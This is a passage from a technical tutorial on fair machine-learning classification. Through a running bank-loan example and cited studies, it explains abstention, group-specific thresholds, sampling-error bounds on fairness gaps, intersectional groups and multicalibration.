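Abstaining makes the remaining decisions more accurate, but not necessarily fairer. If the bank in the running example defers everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the error rate among the people it still decides on falls from 25% to 18%. It approves 51% of those people in A and 41% in B, so the gap is still 10 points. It also defers 32.5% of B, compared with 24% of A.

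*FairlyUncertain* (2024) found the same pattern in a benchmark. Abstention reduced errors without balancing outcomes between groups, and methods that did not abstain performed best on five of six fairness measures. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstention can even widen accuracy gaps between groups while average accuracy improves, although it can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group before it abstains. A model also tends to be less confident about people in small groups, because it has seen few examples of them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) therefore proposes abstaining only when the data give positive evidence against both possible decisions, so that a group's small size is not itself a reason to defer decisions about its members.

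In *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) let a classifier abstain, but require every group to have the same approval rate among the people it does decide. The bank chooses what share of each group the classifier must decide. They prove that the most accurate rule meeting these conditions gives each group its own threshold and its own band of deferred scores, whose position and width can differ between groups.

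Suppose, in a version of the running example, that each group has 500 applicants, and the bank defers 50 people in A who score just above 0.5 and 50 in B who score just below it. It then approves 200 of the remaining 450 people in each group, which satisfies demographic parity without reversing any decisions. The error rate among the applicants it decides on falls from 25% to about 23%.

Their algorithm finds the bands with a linear program that fits two numbers per group. It needs the base model's scores and people's groups, but no outcomes, because neither approval rates nor deferral rates depend on who repays. The bank can therefore use records of applicants whose outcomes it never learned, and collect more records from a small group without waiting to see whether loans are repaid.

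Schreuder and Chzhen prove two guarantees, both of which hold with high probability:

- Each group's deferral rate will be close to its target and its approval rate close to the overall one, however poor the base model is. The permitted error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people sampled from a group, so halving it takes four times as many people.
- The error rate will be close to that of the best possible rule if the base model's scores are close to the true probabilities and the samples are large.

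The first guarantee is useful only for large samples. With two groups of 500 people, a deferral rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound on the difference in approval rates is too loose to rule out any value.

The method did much better in practice than this bound guarantees. On the Adult data, it equalised approval rates, and with moderate deferral rates it matched or exceeded the original model's accuracy in both groups. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, deferring 1% was enough to keep the original accuracy and make the decisions much fairer, but the results varied more between data splits. The random forest gave many people identical scores, so the method missed its target deferral rates until Schreuder and Chzhen added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties.

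These results cover only the cases that the classifier decides. In the running example, the loan officer receives 50 people from A whom the model would have approved and 50 from B whom it would have refused. If the officer follows the model's scores, the bank ends up with 250 loans in A and 200 in B, as before. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their approach assumes the human decides the deferred cases accurately and fairly. They contrast it with "learning to defer", which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018. That method trains the model to account for the human's errors and biases, but it does not let the bank set the number of cases it will have to review.

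## How many parameters are learned and how much they can overfit

Post-processing learns very few numbers from data. A pair of thresholds is two numbers, while the neural network that produces the scores may have millions of weights. With two large groups, post-processing usually overfits very little, because each threshold is learned from many people. It can overfit more when a group is small, even if it learns only a few numbers.

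### Counting the learned numbers

The table counts what each method fits to the adjustment set. For comparison, it ends with ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network.

| Method | Two groups | K groups |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold per group | 2 | K |
| Reject-option band with a movable centre | 2 | 2 |
| Flip probabilities | 4 | 2K |
| Randomised thresholds | up to 6 | up to 3K |
| Temperature scaling | 2 | K |
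| Platt scaling | 4 | 2K |
| Histogram binning with ten bins | 20 | 10K |
| Isotonic regression | grows with the data | grows with the data |
| Last layer of ResNet-18 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| All of ResNet-18 | about 11 million | about 11 million |

Hardt and colleagues ignore sampling error because, with two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, their method needs only "8 parameters that can be estimated to very high accuracy from samples". These parameters are the shares of people in each combination of group, outcome and decision. They add the condition that both groups and outcomes be "reasonably well balanced".

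Overfitting depends more on the number of people in each group-label cell (each combination of group and outcome) than on the number of parameters. Suppose a bank has 10,000 past loans, divided equally between groups A and B. If half the borrowers in each group repaid, each cell contains 2,500 people, and an estimated false positive rate of 20% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If only 2% of each group defaulted, each group has 100 defaulters and the standard error rises to 4 points, even though the bank still learns eight parameters from 10,000 people.

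Under equal opportunity, each group's threshold is a cutoff in the sorted scores of that group's members who repaid their loans, so its accuracy depends on how many of them there are.

### From a count to a bound

A threshold also raises a problem that the eight parameters do not cover. The bank looks at the error rates for many possible thresholds and then picks the ones it likes best, so it needs all of those estimates to be good, not just one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Massart proved in 1990, solves this problem in three steps:

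1. Take one cell with m people. For every threshold, compare the share of the m people who score above it with the true share in the population. The chance that the largest of these errors exceeds e is at most 2 × exp(−2me²).
2. With K groups there are 2K cells, so the chance that any of them has an error above e is at most 4K × exp(−2me²).
3. Set this chance equal to d and solve for e.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − d, every estimated error rate at every threshold in every group is within this distance of the truth:

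e = √(ln(4K/d)/(2m))

For the bank with 10,000 people, two equal groups and balanced outcomes, m is 2,500, and with d = 0.05 the bound is 3.2 percentage points. A gap between two groups involves two error rates, so thresholds that exactly equalise the rates on the adjustment set leave a true gap of at most 6.4 points.

| People per cell | Bound on each error rate | Bound on the gap | Typical gap at a true positive rate of 80% |
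|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.9 points | 31.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 250 | 10.1 points | 20.1 points | 3.6 points |
| 2,500 | 3.2 points | 6.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 80,000 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the true gap, which is much smaller than the bound because the bound has to hold for every threshold at once. The last row corresponds to the 320,000 records that Cruz and Hardt had for adjustment on their income dataset, if those records were divided equally among four cells. The row for 250 people matches the bank with 5,000 past loans, which would typically have a gap of a few points but could not rule out a gap of 20 points.

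The number of groups K has little effect on the bound through the logarithm but a large effect through m, because more groups leave fewer people in each cell. With fifty equal groups, the bound for the same 10,000 people exceeds 20 points. When cells differ in size, each has its own m. In the example with 2% defaulters, the bound is 2.3 points for true positive rates and 15.9 for false positive rates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) similarly measures the data an auditor needs for demographic parity by the minimum number of people from each group rather than the total.

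The bound also covers randomised methods. A randomised threshold gives a weighted average of the error rates at two thresholds, so its estimation error cannot exceed the larger of theirs. Flipping decisions multiplies the estimation error by p₁ − p₀, which lies between −1 and 1. The total error rate is also a weighted average, so if the bank knows the base rates and group sizes, accuracy cannot overfit by more than the bound. For demographic parity, the bank counts whole groups instead of cells, which lowers the bound in the balanced example to 2.1 points.

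### Why the base model's complexity drops out

The formula does not depend on the base model. After training, even a network with a billion weights is a fixed rule that gives each applicant one score. The scores of the m people in a cell of the adjustment set are then independent draws from the distribution of scores in that cell, and the inequality holds for any distribution of real numbers. A bad model's scores are less useful, but the bank can measure its error rates just as precisely.

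*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) uses the same inequality for models that predict a quantity, such as income. It proves a limit on unfairness that holds regardless of the quality of the base model. The limit depends on how many points of the distribution the adjustment has to match, because matching more points requires more data.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a method that divides people into intervals of another variable and fits an adjustment in each. Using more intervals makes the adjustment more precise in principle, but leaves fewer people in each and makes empty cells more likely. The paper advises against fine divisions when samples are small or groups are unbalanced.

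All this requires an adjustment set that was not used to train the model. If the model was trained on the same people, their scores depend on their own recorded outcomes and are no longer independent draws from the distribution of new applicants' scores. The model's complexity then matters a great deal, because a complex model can memorise those outcomes.

### A guarantee built into the choice of thresholds

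The bound tells the bank how far its thresholds might miss. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, use sampling error to choose the thresholds in the first place. For equal opportunity, their method works as follows:

1. The bank chooses the largest gap it will accept, α, and the chance of failure it will accept, δ.
2. It sorts the repayers' scores in each group and treats pairs of those scores, one from each group, as candidate thresholds.
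3. For each pair, it calculates the chance that the true gap exceeds α. If a threshold is the kth lowest of n repayers' scores, the share of future repayers who score below it follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, whatever the scores themselves look like.
4. It discards pairs whose chance of failure exceeds δ and picks the remaining pair with the lowest estimated error.

The method needs a minimum number of repayers in each group:

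n ≥ ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − α)

For a gap of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 72 repayers per group. Equalised odds replaces δ/2 with δ/4 and requires 86 people in every cell. Demographic parity is the easiest of the three to guarantee, because the 72 people it needs per group can be either repayers or defaulters.

These minimums ensure only that at least one candidate passes. At the minimum size, that candidate is the pair in which each group's threshold equals the highest score among its repayers, so the bank lends to almost nobody. A pair of thresholds with true positive rates near 80% would need about 490 repayers per group to meet the same standard.

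The bank also needs more data because it chooses among candidates after seeing the data. The final guarantee that Li and colleagues prove accounts for this by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of candidates. With one candidate for each repayer in a group, the requirement rises from about 490 to about 2,300. The general bound, which covers every possible pair, would require about 4,060.

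The FaiREE paper compares its method with FairBayes on artificial data with 1,000 records and 60 features, with both set to allow a gap of at most 8 points. FairBayes had an average gap of 11.7 points on test data, and in the worst 5% of runs the gap was at least 26.5. FaiREE's figures were 2.8 and 7.3, but its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 66.3% for FairBayes. On a second artificial dataset, FairBayes exceeded the limit by much more, with an average gap of 25.1 points.

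Chance errors in two thresholds probably explain only part of this. On the Adult census data, with 45,222 records, FairBayes had an average gap of about 10 points whether the permitted gap was 7, 10 or 14. Sampling error should be small with that many records, and it would not explain why the gap stayed about the same when the limit changed. Inaccurate scores, or scores that fit their training data too closely, are more likely causes. The comparison is therefore better evidence that FaiREE's guarantee holds than that ordinary thresholds overfit badly.

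### Fairness constraints during training

A training-time constraint is met by changing the model's weights, so as many parameters can be fitted to the fairness requirement as the model has. A common version adds a penalty for the gap between groups to the training loss. A network with enough weights can classify every training example correctly, which gives each group a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% on the training data. The penalty is then zero and does nothing to make the network treat new people fairly.

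Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this problem in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, splitting 223,413 images 80:20 between training and validation, and tested it on a separate set that radiologists had labelled. They measured the area under the ROC curve for men and for women, and averaged the gap over the five conditions.

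| Fairness penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Equal loss for men and women | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Equalised odds | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Demographic parity | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Equalised odds, applied to validation images | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 9.1 points |

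They concluded that the penalties overfit and can leave a model less fair than ordinary training does. It is clear that the penalties didn't help much, but unclear whether they did harm. The test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them of women, so a few images can move the gap by several points. On the validation set of nearly 45,000 images, the first three penalties changed the gap by less than half a point in either direction. The equal-loss penalty, the one apparent success, also widened the differences between age groups for the condition on which it had helped most.

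Their experiment on face recognition is more convincing. They trained a network to separate women's faces by a wider margin, because networks trained in the ordinary way recognised women less accurately than men. This cut the gap in accuracy from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set, but widened it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on 9,177 photographs of people who were not in the training set.

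Cherepanova and colleagues left post-processing for future work and did not try group thresholds, flips or recalibration. Their closest method added a network on top of a trained face recogniser to remove information about gender. At its strongest setting, it cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women.

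They also applied the penalties to held-out images, as in the last row of the table. This did not help because, although the network had not seen these images before, training could still adjust every weight to fit them. Overfitting cannot explain why the gap on the held-out images themselves also rose slightly. That happened because the penalty was a poor substitute for the measure they cared about.

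Laakom and colleagues saw fairness overfitting double with some penalties on COMPAS. This is firmer evidence because each point in their graphs averages 1,050 runs. Their results on the Adult data were consistent with their theory. Overfitting can double even when a model becomes fairer to new people. For example, if a penalty cut the training gap from 10 points to 1 and the test gap from 11 points to 3, overfitting, the difference between the two gaps, would double from 1 point to 2.

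For equalised odds, they measure unfairness as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates. When the cell sizes are fixed, their bound becomes:

expected overfitting ≤ √(2 × n × I)/(size of the smallest cell + 2)

Here n is the number of training examples and I is the mutual information between the trained model and its training data, which measures how much information the model contains about that data. Having few parameters helps keep I small, because two thresholds can hold little information, far less than a network that memorises its data. The size of the smallest cell is a separate factor, and having few parameters does not increase it.

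A simple remedy based on the theory is to draw equal numbers of men and women for each small batch of training examples. With 2,500 COMPAS records, this cut the test gap in approval rates from 2.6 to 0.3 points for one penalty and from 9.8 to 0.8 for another. With 250 records, the same two gaps fell only from 5.6 to 4.2 and from 10.1 to 5.9, so balancing the batches does not fully make up for having little data.

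Laakom and colleagues did not test post-processing either. Both studies show that a flexible model can overfit a fairness requirement, but neither measures how much better a pair of thresholds would have done on the same data.

### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only a network's last layer involves more parameters than setting two thresholds, but fewer than retraining all 11 million weights. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into a score. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with ResNet-18 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the group attribute. The table shows the violation of equalised odds, averaged over twenty runs.

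| What they fitted | Images used for fitting | Gap in training | Gap on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with a fairness penalty | Training set | 0.0 points | 49.9 points |
| Last layer, no penalty | Validation set | 30.8 points | 32.7 points |
| Last layer, with a penalty | Validation set | 17.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Last layer, no penalty | Balanced set | 10.0 points | 20.7 points |
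| Last layer, with a penalty | Balanced set | 3.1 points | 10.7 points |

Retraining only the last layer greatly reduced the overfitting. The best version had a test gap of 10.7 points instead of 49.9, while weighted average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 89.2%. On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, where the task was to predict age, the gap grew from 0.2 points in training to 14.1 on test images for the whole network, and from 1.1 to 2.6 for the best last-layer version.

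The remaining overfitting on CelebA probably comes partly from reused data, as well as from the number of weights. The balanced set contains 1,569 images from each cell, including every blond man in the training and validation sets, and the network had already trained on 1,387 of those men. With this set, the gap grew by 8 to 11 points between fitting and testing. With validation images alone, it changed by less than 3 points, although the last layer has the same number of weights in both cases, about a thousand. The test set has only 180 blond men, so these figures are imprecise.

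### Fitting thresholds to memorised data

Fitting thresholds to the training set can fail for the same reason that a training-time penalty does. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) present *OxonFair*, a toolkit for setting group thresholds, and give three examples in which the base model made no errors on its training data. They compared a training-time method from the Fairlearn toolkit with their own thresholds, fitted to held-out data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates.

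| Base model and data | Training-time method: training, test | Held-out thresholds: validation, test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0%, 8.8% | 2.0%, 1.1% |
| Random forest, Adult | 0%, 7.5% | 1.6%, 3.3% |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0%, 11.8% | 0.6%, 2.9% |

The method that failed here was applied during training, but thresholds fitted to the same training data would also fail. A model with no training errors scores every repayer above its threshold and every defaulter below it. Both groups therefore have error rates of zero on that data, so the bank finds no gap to correct and leaves the threshold unchanged. New applicants then face whatever gap the unadjusted model has.

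The damage from fitting thresholds to the model's training data depends on how much the model has memorised. When Delaney and colleagues required each leaf of a random forest to contain at least 20 people, error rates on the training, validation and test sets were broadly similar. On COMPAS, which they judged too small for a validation set, they fitted thresholds to the training data and still matched or beat other toolkits. A bank can check whether reusing the training data is safe by comparing each cell's error rates on that data with those on fresh data, but if it has enough fresh data for this check, it may as well use the fresh data to fit the thresholds.

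Thresholds set on fresh data can still overfit if a cell is small. Delaney and colleagues also set thresholds for a hate-speech detector, keeping the gap in true positive rates between men and women under 5 points on validation data. They tried six versions, which differed in the accuracy measure they maximised and in whether they used true or predicted gender. On test data, the gap exceeded 5 points in five of the six and reached 13 in the worst. They attribute the instability to the small number of hateful posts, since only those posts count towards a true positive rate. When they applied the same procedure to comments from another source, with three religious groups, the gap stayed under 5 points in all six versions.

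### Tuning repeatedly on one adjustment set

Developers usually fit thresholds more than once. A bank might try a base model, fit the thresholds, look at the gap, then change the model and try again with the same adjustment set. Each attempt makes it more likely that a small gap will appear by chance.

If the bank lists its models in advance, the bound on each error rate increases modestly. For 100 models, the bound has to cover 100 times as many curves, so 4K/d becomes 400K/d. With 2,500 people per cell, this raises the bound from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

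The bound is much larger if each result influences the next attempt. Suppose the bank tests 100 models in turn and, after each, chooses between two ways to continue depending on whether the gap shrank. It sees only 100 models, but different data could have led it to any of about 2¹⁰⁰. Covering all of them raises the bound to 12.2 points. This is a worst case, and ordinary tuning will usually overfit less, but the bank has no simple way to know how much less.

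Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, prove a more general result of this kind. They limit how much each round reveals about the data and show that these amounts add up. The total covers whichever version the developer selects, even if the developer reviews the whole history before choosing. Deciding to stop early also adds to the total if it involves another look at the data.

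A model may reveal almost nothing about people's group membership and still have a parity gap that differs between the sample and the population. For the gap measured in the sample to carry over to the population, the model must reveal little about group membership and the other features taken together.

The bank should decide in advance which models and fairness limits it will try, and look at the test set only at the end. If it changes the model after seeing the test result, the test set has become part of the adjustment data, and the bank needs new records for an unbiased measurement.

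### When the population changes

Every guarantee so far depends on new applicants coming from the same population as the adjustment set. If they do not, thresholds can fail even without overfitting. Suppose the bank knows its error rates perfectly and gives both groups a true positive rate of 80%. Then a large employer closes in the area where many members of B live, and the scores of B's reliable borrowers fall. If only 70% of them now reach the threshold, the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points, and no number of records from before the closure would have prevented it.

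A bank can tell overfitting from a change in the population by testing on two sets of people. Overfitting appears on held-out applicants from the same period as the adjustment set, while a change in the population appears only on later applicants. With 2,500 repayers per group in both the adjustment set and the later sample, sampling error would typically produce a measured gap of about 1.6 points, so a gap of 10 points would almost certainly mean something had changed. Lamba and colleagues checked group thresholds on a later period's data, which tested for both problems at once.

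Combining data from several periods only partly solves the problem. Zamani and colleagues extend their results to batches of data from different populations, but the guarantee applies to the average of those populations, weighted by the number of records from each. It does not cover a new population or deliberate attempts to shift the data.

A new version of the base model has a similar effect, because a score of 0.4 may no longer mean what it did. If a vendor updates its model, the bank has to refit its thresholds even if its applicants haven't changed. Refitting two thresholds takes seconds, but the bank must first collect enough recent outcomes in every cell, which can take a year or more for loans.

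## Fitting the adjustment to many identity groups

Filling every cell with recent outcomes becomes much harder when a bank considers several attributes at once. An intersectional group combines two or more attributes, such as Black women over 60. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) traces the idea to Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality" and showed that Black women experience discrimination beyond what comes from being Black or being a woman. The gaps between these groups can be large. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which the accuracy of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs was over 30% lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

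The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes make 2⁵ = 32 groups, so the bank needs 32 thresholds or 64 flip probabilities. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, note that the number of fairness constraints grows exponentially too.

The table shows the same 10,000 past borrowers divided into more and more groups of equal size. Half of each group repaid, and the true positive rate is 70% in every group. The bound is the 95% bound on sampling error from the previous section.

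| Groups (one threshold each) | Flip probabilities | People per cell | Bound on each error rate | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 3.2 points | 1 point |
| 8 | 16 | 625 | 7.2 points | 5 points |
| 32 | 64 | 156 | 15.8 points | 15 points |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 20.4 points | 21 points |

Most of the increase in the bound comes from the smaller cells, not from the extra thresholds. If the bank had fifty groups with 2,500 people still in each cell, the bound would be 4.1 points, less than one point higher than with two groups. The bank would need about 410,000 borrowers to bring the bound for fifty groups back to 3.2 points.

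Xian and Zhao prove a bound for a more general method, which also covers people whose group the bank has to predict. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap on new people exceeds the permitted gap by at most:

(1/share of people in the smallest group) × √(number of groups/number of people)

For equalised odds, a "group" here means the members of one identity group who share the same label. Doubling the number of groups without shrinking the smallest raises this limit by about 41%, but halving the smallest group's share doubles it.

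### Gaps that chance creates

The last column of the table shows the gap that can appear by chance when no real gap exists. Suppose the bank's model treats all fifty groups alike and approves 70% of the reliable borrowers in each. With 100 reliable borrowers per group, each estimated approval rate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The highest of fifty such estimates is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, and the lowest is 2.25 below it. The bank can therefore expect to see rates of about 80% in one group and 60% in another, a gap of about 21 points before rounding.

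Correcting this gap would do harm. If the bank sets each group's threshold so that the group's rate in the adjustment set is exactly 70%, it lowers the threshold for the group that showed 60% and raises it for the group that showed 80%. About 80% of the first group's reliable future applicants will then get a loan, but only about 60% of the second group's will. The true gap will have grown from zero to about 21 points, though the adjustment set will show none.

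The bank can use a simulation to estimate how large a gap to expect from chance. The simulation draws 100 repayers for each group at the overall rate of 70%, records the gap between the best and worst groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The gap exceeds about 26 points in only 5% of runs, so a larger gap in the bank's data would be good evidence of a real difference. A smaller gap would not prove that the groups are alike, because this much random variation could easily obscure real differences of several points.

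### Empty cells and the lowest ROC curve

Groups of equal size are the best case. Suppose instead that each of five attributes applies to 10% of people, independently of the others. Of 10,000 borrowers, about 5,900 have none of the attributes, about 73 have any particular pair and no others, and about eight have any particular three and no others. Half of the 32 groups average about eight members or fewer. If 10% of borrowers default, a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no defaulters. Its false positive rate is then undefined, so a linear program for equalised odds cannot constrain it.

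Equalised odds also limits every group to the performance of the worst-predicted one, and when groups are small, chance helps to decide which group looks worst. If all fifty groups can truly reach a true positive rate of 70% at the same false positive rate, the lowest of the fifty estimates will still be about 60%, so exact equalised odds would bring the other 49 groups down to that level. The bank would turn away one in seven of the reliable borrowers it could have approved, because of noise in one group's data.

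Without random flips, there may be no useful solution. Morina and colleagues warn that if the fairness limits are too strict, the only thresholds that satisfy them may approve everyone or refuse everyone.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to merge groups. If the bank combines fifty groups into ten, each cell has 500 people, the bound falls to 8.2 points and the expected chance gap falls to about 6. But the bank can no longer see differences within a merged group. If half of a group's members have a true positive rate of 60% and the other half have a rate of 80%, the merged rate of 70% looks normal.

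A second option is to adjust for single attributes and ignore their combinations. Five yes-or-no attributes define ten overlapping groups, such as women, men, over-60s and under-60s. If the attributes divide people evenly, each group has about 5,000 of the 10,000 borrowers. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* shows that the best adjustment for overlapping groups needs only one parameter per group under a variety of fairness constraints. Under demographic parity, for example, each group an applicant belongs to shifts their threshold by a fixed amount. The bank then fits ten numbers instead of 32 and estimates each from far more data, but it can no longer correct a gap that exists only in a combination of attributes.

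Shrinkage keeps all the groups but pulls each one's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls small groups furthest:

shrunk rate = (n × group's rate + k × overall rate)/(n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the cell, and k is the weight given to the overall average, measured in people. The bank can estimate k by comparing the observed spread in rates with the spread that chance would produce. If the rates in fifty groups have a standard deviation of 6.8 points and chance alone would produce 4.6, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 5 points (√(6.8² − 4.6²)). With an overall rate of 70%, k is then about 83. A group of 100 with an observed rate of 60% gets a shrunk rate of 64.5%, and the typical error of such estimates falls from 4.6 points to 3.4. If the observed spread is no larger than chance would produce, k becomes very large and the bank makes almost no correction.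 To set thresholds this way, the bank applies the formula to the group's rates at every threshold.

Shrinkage hurts small groups that the model really does treat badly. A cell of ten people with an observed rate of 40% gets a shrunk rate of about 67%, so the bank would hardly correct the cell's threshold even if the true rate were 40%. Shrinking towards similar groups may help. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest learning about Black women partly from Black men, but only in very specific circumstances, since the two groups may differ in the way that matters.

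The bank can also use the relaxed linear program to permit a gap. If it permits 5 points, it must still remove most of a 21-point gap that arose by chance, so the limit has to reflect the sample size. Xian and Zhao found that when they set very small limits, improvements on the fitting data did not always carry over to new data, and accuracy fell faster. They attribute this to overfitting and to errors in predicting people's groups, since they did not give the classifier each person's group. A wider limit avoids correcting gaps that arose by chance but also leaves real gaps in place.

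Finally, the bank can set a minimum group size and make no separate adjustment below it. The minimum should be a number of people in the smallest cell, because the number a percentage represents depends on the size of the dataset. A group with 0.5% of 10,000 borrowers has 50 members, perhaps 25 of them repayers, and a true positive rate of 70% then has a standard error of 9 points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 230 repayers. A minimum keeps the bank from making corrections based on noise, but it leaves the people in smaller groups unprotected, and they may need protection most.

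### An experiment with sixteen groups

Morina and colleagues tested intersectional post-processing on the Adult income data, with about 32,000 training records. They merged the two rarest racial categories, then combined race with sex and two age bands to form 16 groups. Their most flexible method learns three numbers per group (a threshold and two flip probabilities), or 48 in total.

They measured unfairness by the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates. If this ratio stays within a limit across all the intersectional groups, it also stays within that limit for each single attribute, because the rate for women, say, is an average of the rates of the intersectional groups that women belong to.

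However, ratios are very unstable when a rate is close to zero. Before the adjustment, the highest false positive rate was about 3,400 times the lowest. A ratio that large almost certainly comes from a group with no false positives in the sample. The method added 0.01 to the count to avoid dividing by zero, so the size of the ratio depends more on that choice than on the model.

Morina and colleagues aimed to cut the ratio by a factor of 400, which still allows one group a false positive rate 8.6 times another's. On the training data, the error rate was 14.1% without any fairness limit, 14.2% with both thresholds and flips, and 15.4% with thresholds alone. On test data, these rates rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so the adjusted models lost no more accuracy than the unadjusted one. They report no overfitting, but suggest cross-validation or making some groups share a threshold in other applications.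 Their result is good evidence about accuracy on this dataset but weaker evidence about fairness, because a limit this loose is much easier to meet than one that allows a gap of only a few points.

In one small group, the method reversed every prediction of a high income because most of those predictions were wrong in the sample. The reversal may reflect a real fault in the model, and Morina and colleagues treat it as a useful warning of one. It could also be due to chance, because the group is small. If a model's positive predictions are right 60% of the time, there is a 32% chance that at least three of a random five will be wrong.

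They also compared ways of measuring intersectional unfairness on artificial data with six groups, one of which contained only 5% of the people. A Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior guess about each group's rate, had the smallest error at every sample size. The prior carried less weight than a single observation, so it prevented rates of exactly zero but shared little information between groups.

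### Fairness gerrymandering

Adjusting single attributes can leave a large gap that the bank does not notice. Suppose the bank's reliable borrowers fall into four equal groups with these true positive rates:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Over 60 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| All ages | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity for sex and for age, yet the gap between younger women and younger men is 20 points. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one side. Wang and colleagues report finding such harms to intersectional groups in their experiments.

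A bank that adjusts for one attribute at a time cannot close the gap, because any adjustment for all women helps older women, who are already ahead, as much as younger women. The bank has to consider combinations of attributes, which brings back the problem of small cells.

### Scores that are right for overlapping groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a way to protect many overlapping groups at once in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Their condition, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a list, and a person can belong to any number of those groups. A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that each group's average score match the share of its members who repay. In the notation used for the earlier definitions, with v for a band of scores and α for the permitted error:

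multiaccuracy: |P(Y = 1 | G = g) − average of S in g| ≤ α, for every listed group g

multicalibration: |P(Y = 1 | S in v, G = g) − average of S in g and v| ≤ α, for every g and v

The usual algorithm for multicalibration works as follows:

1. Divide the scores into bands, such as ten of equal width.
2. For each listed group and each band, compare the average score with the share who repaid.
3. If they differ by more than α, shift the scores of everyone in that group and band by the difference.
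4. Repeat until no such difference remains, because a correction for one group can upset another.

The bank must also record each correction. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes how to save the corrections in a list and apply them to new people's scores in the same order.

Suppose a multiaccuracy algorithm corrects the average scores of two groups, women and over-60s. Everyone starts with a score of 0.50, but the true repayment rates are 50% for younger men, 60% for younger women and older men, and 70% for older women, in four groups of equal size. Women repay 65% of the time, so the algorithm first adds 0.15 to their scores. The over-60s now have an average score of 0.575 but also repay 65% of the time, so it adds 0.075 to theirs. This makes women's average score too high by 0.0375, which the next correction subtracts. The corrections shrink until the total added is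 0.10 for women and 0.10 for over-60s, with older women receiving both. This gives all four intersections the right score without estimating a separate rate for older women.

This works because the errors are additive. If the true repayment rates followed the gerrymandered pattern in the table above and everyone had a score of 0.70, the average score would match the repayment rate both for women and for over-60s, so the algorithm would change nothing. It would detect the errors only if the list of groups included combinations of sex and age.

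Multicalibration also does not equalise error rates, for the same reason that calibration within two groups does not, but it can help indirectly. The one-parameter-per-group adjustment in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) starts from multicalibrated scores, so a bank could multicalibrate its scores first and set thresholds afterwards.

The data requirements can be severe. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, report that the number of people needed to guarantee that the original algorithm works on new data typically grows in proportion to:

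1/(α⁴ × w^1.5)

where w is the width of a band. Halving the permitted error multiplies the requirement by 16. The smallest group's share matters too, since known bounds grow in proportion to one divided by that share. More than two outcomes make matters worse, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls multicalibration practically infeasible with more than a few classes.

### When multicalibration helps

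Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and they left out any group with less than 0.5% of the data. They measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

On tabular data, the algorithms gave neural networks no statistically significant improvement on most datasets. On American medical survey data, for instance, the worst group's error was 8.6 points for an untreated network, 10.4 after the original algorithm and 7.6 after a newer one, a difference within the variation between runs. Models that started with poor scores gained much more. For naive Bayes, a simple model known for overconfidence, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error from 28.7 to 10.4 points. Isotonic regression, fitted once to everyone's scores regardless of group,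 reduced it to 12.2.

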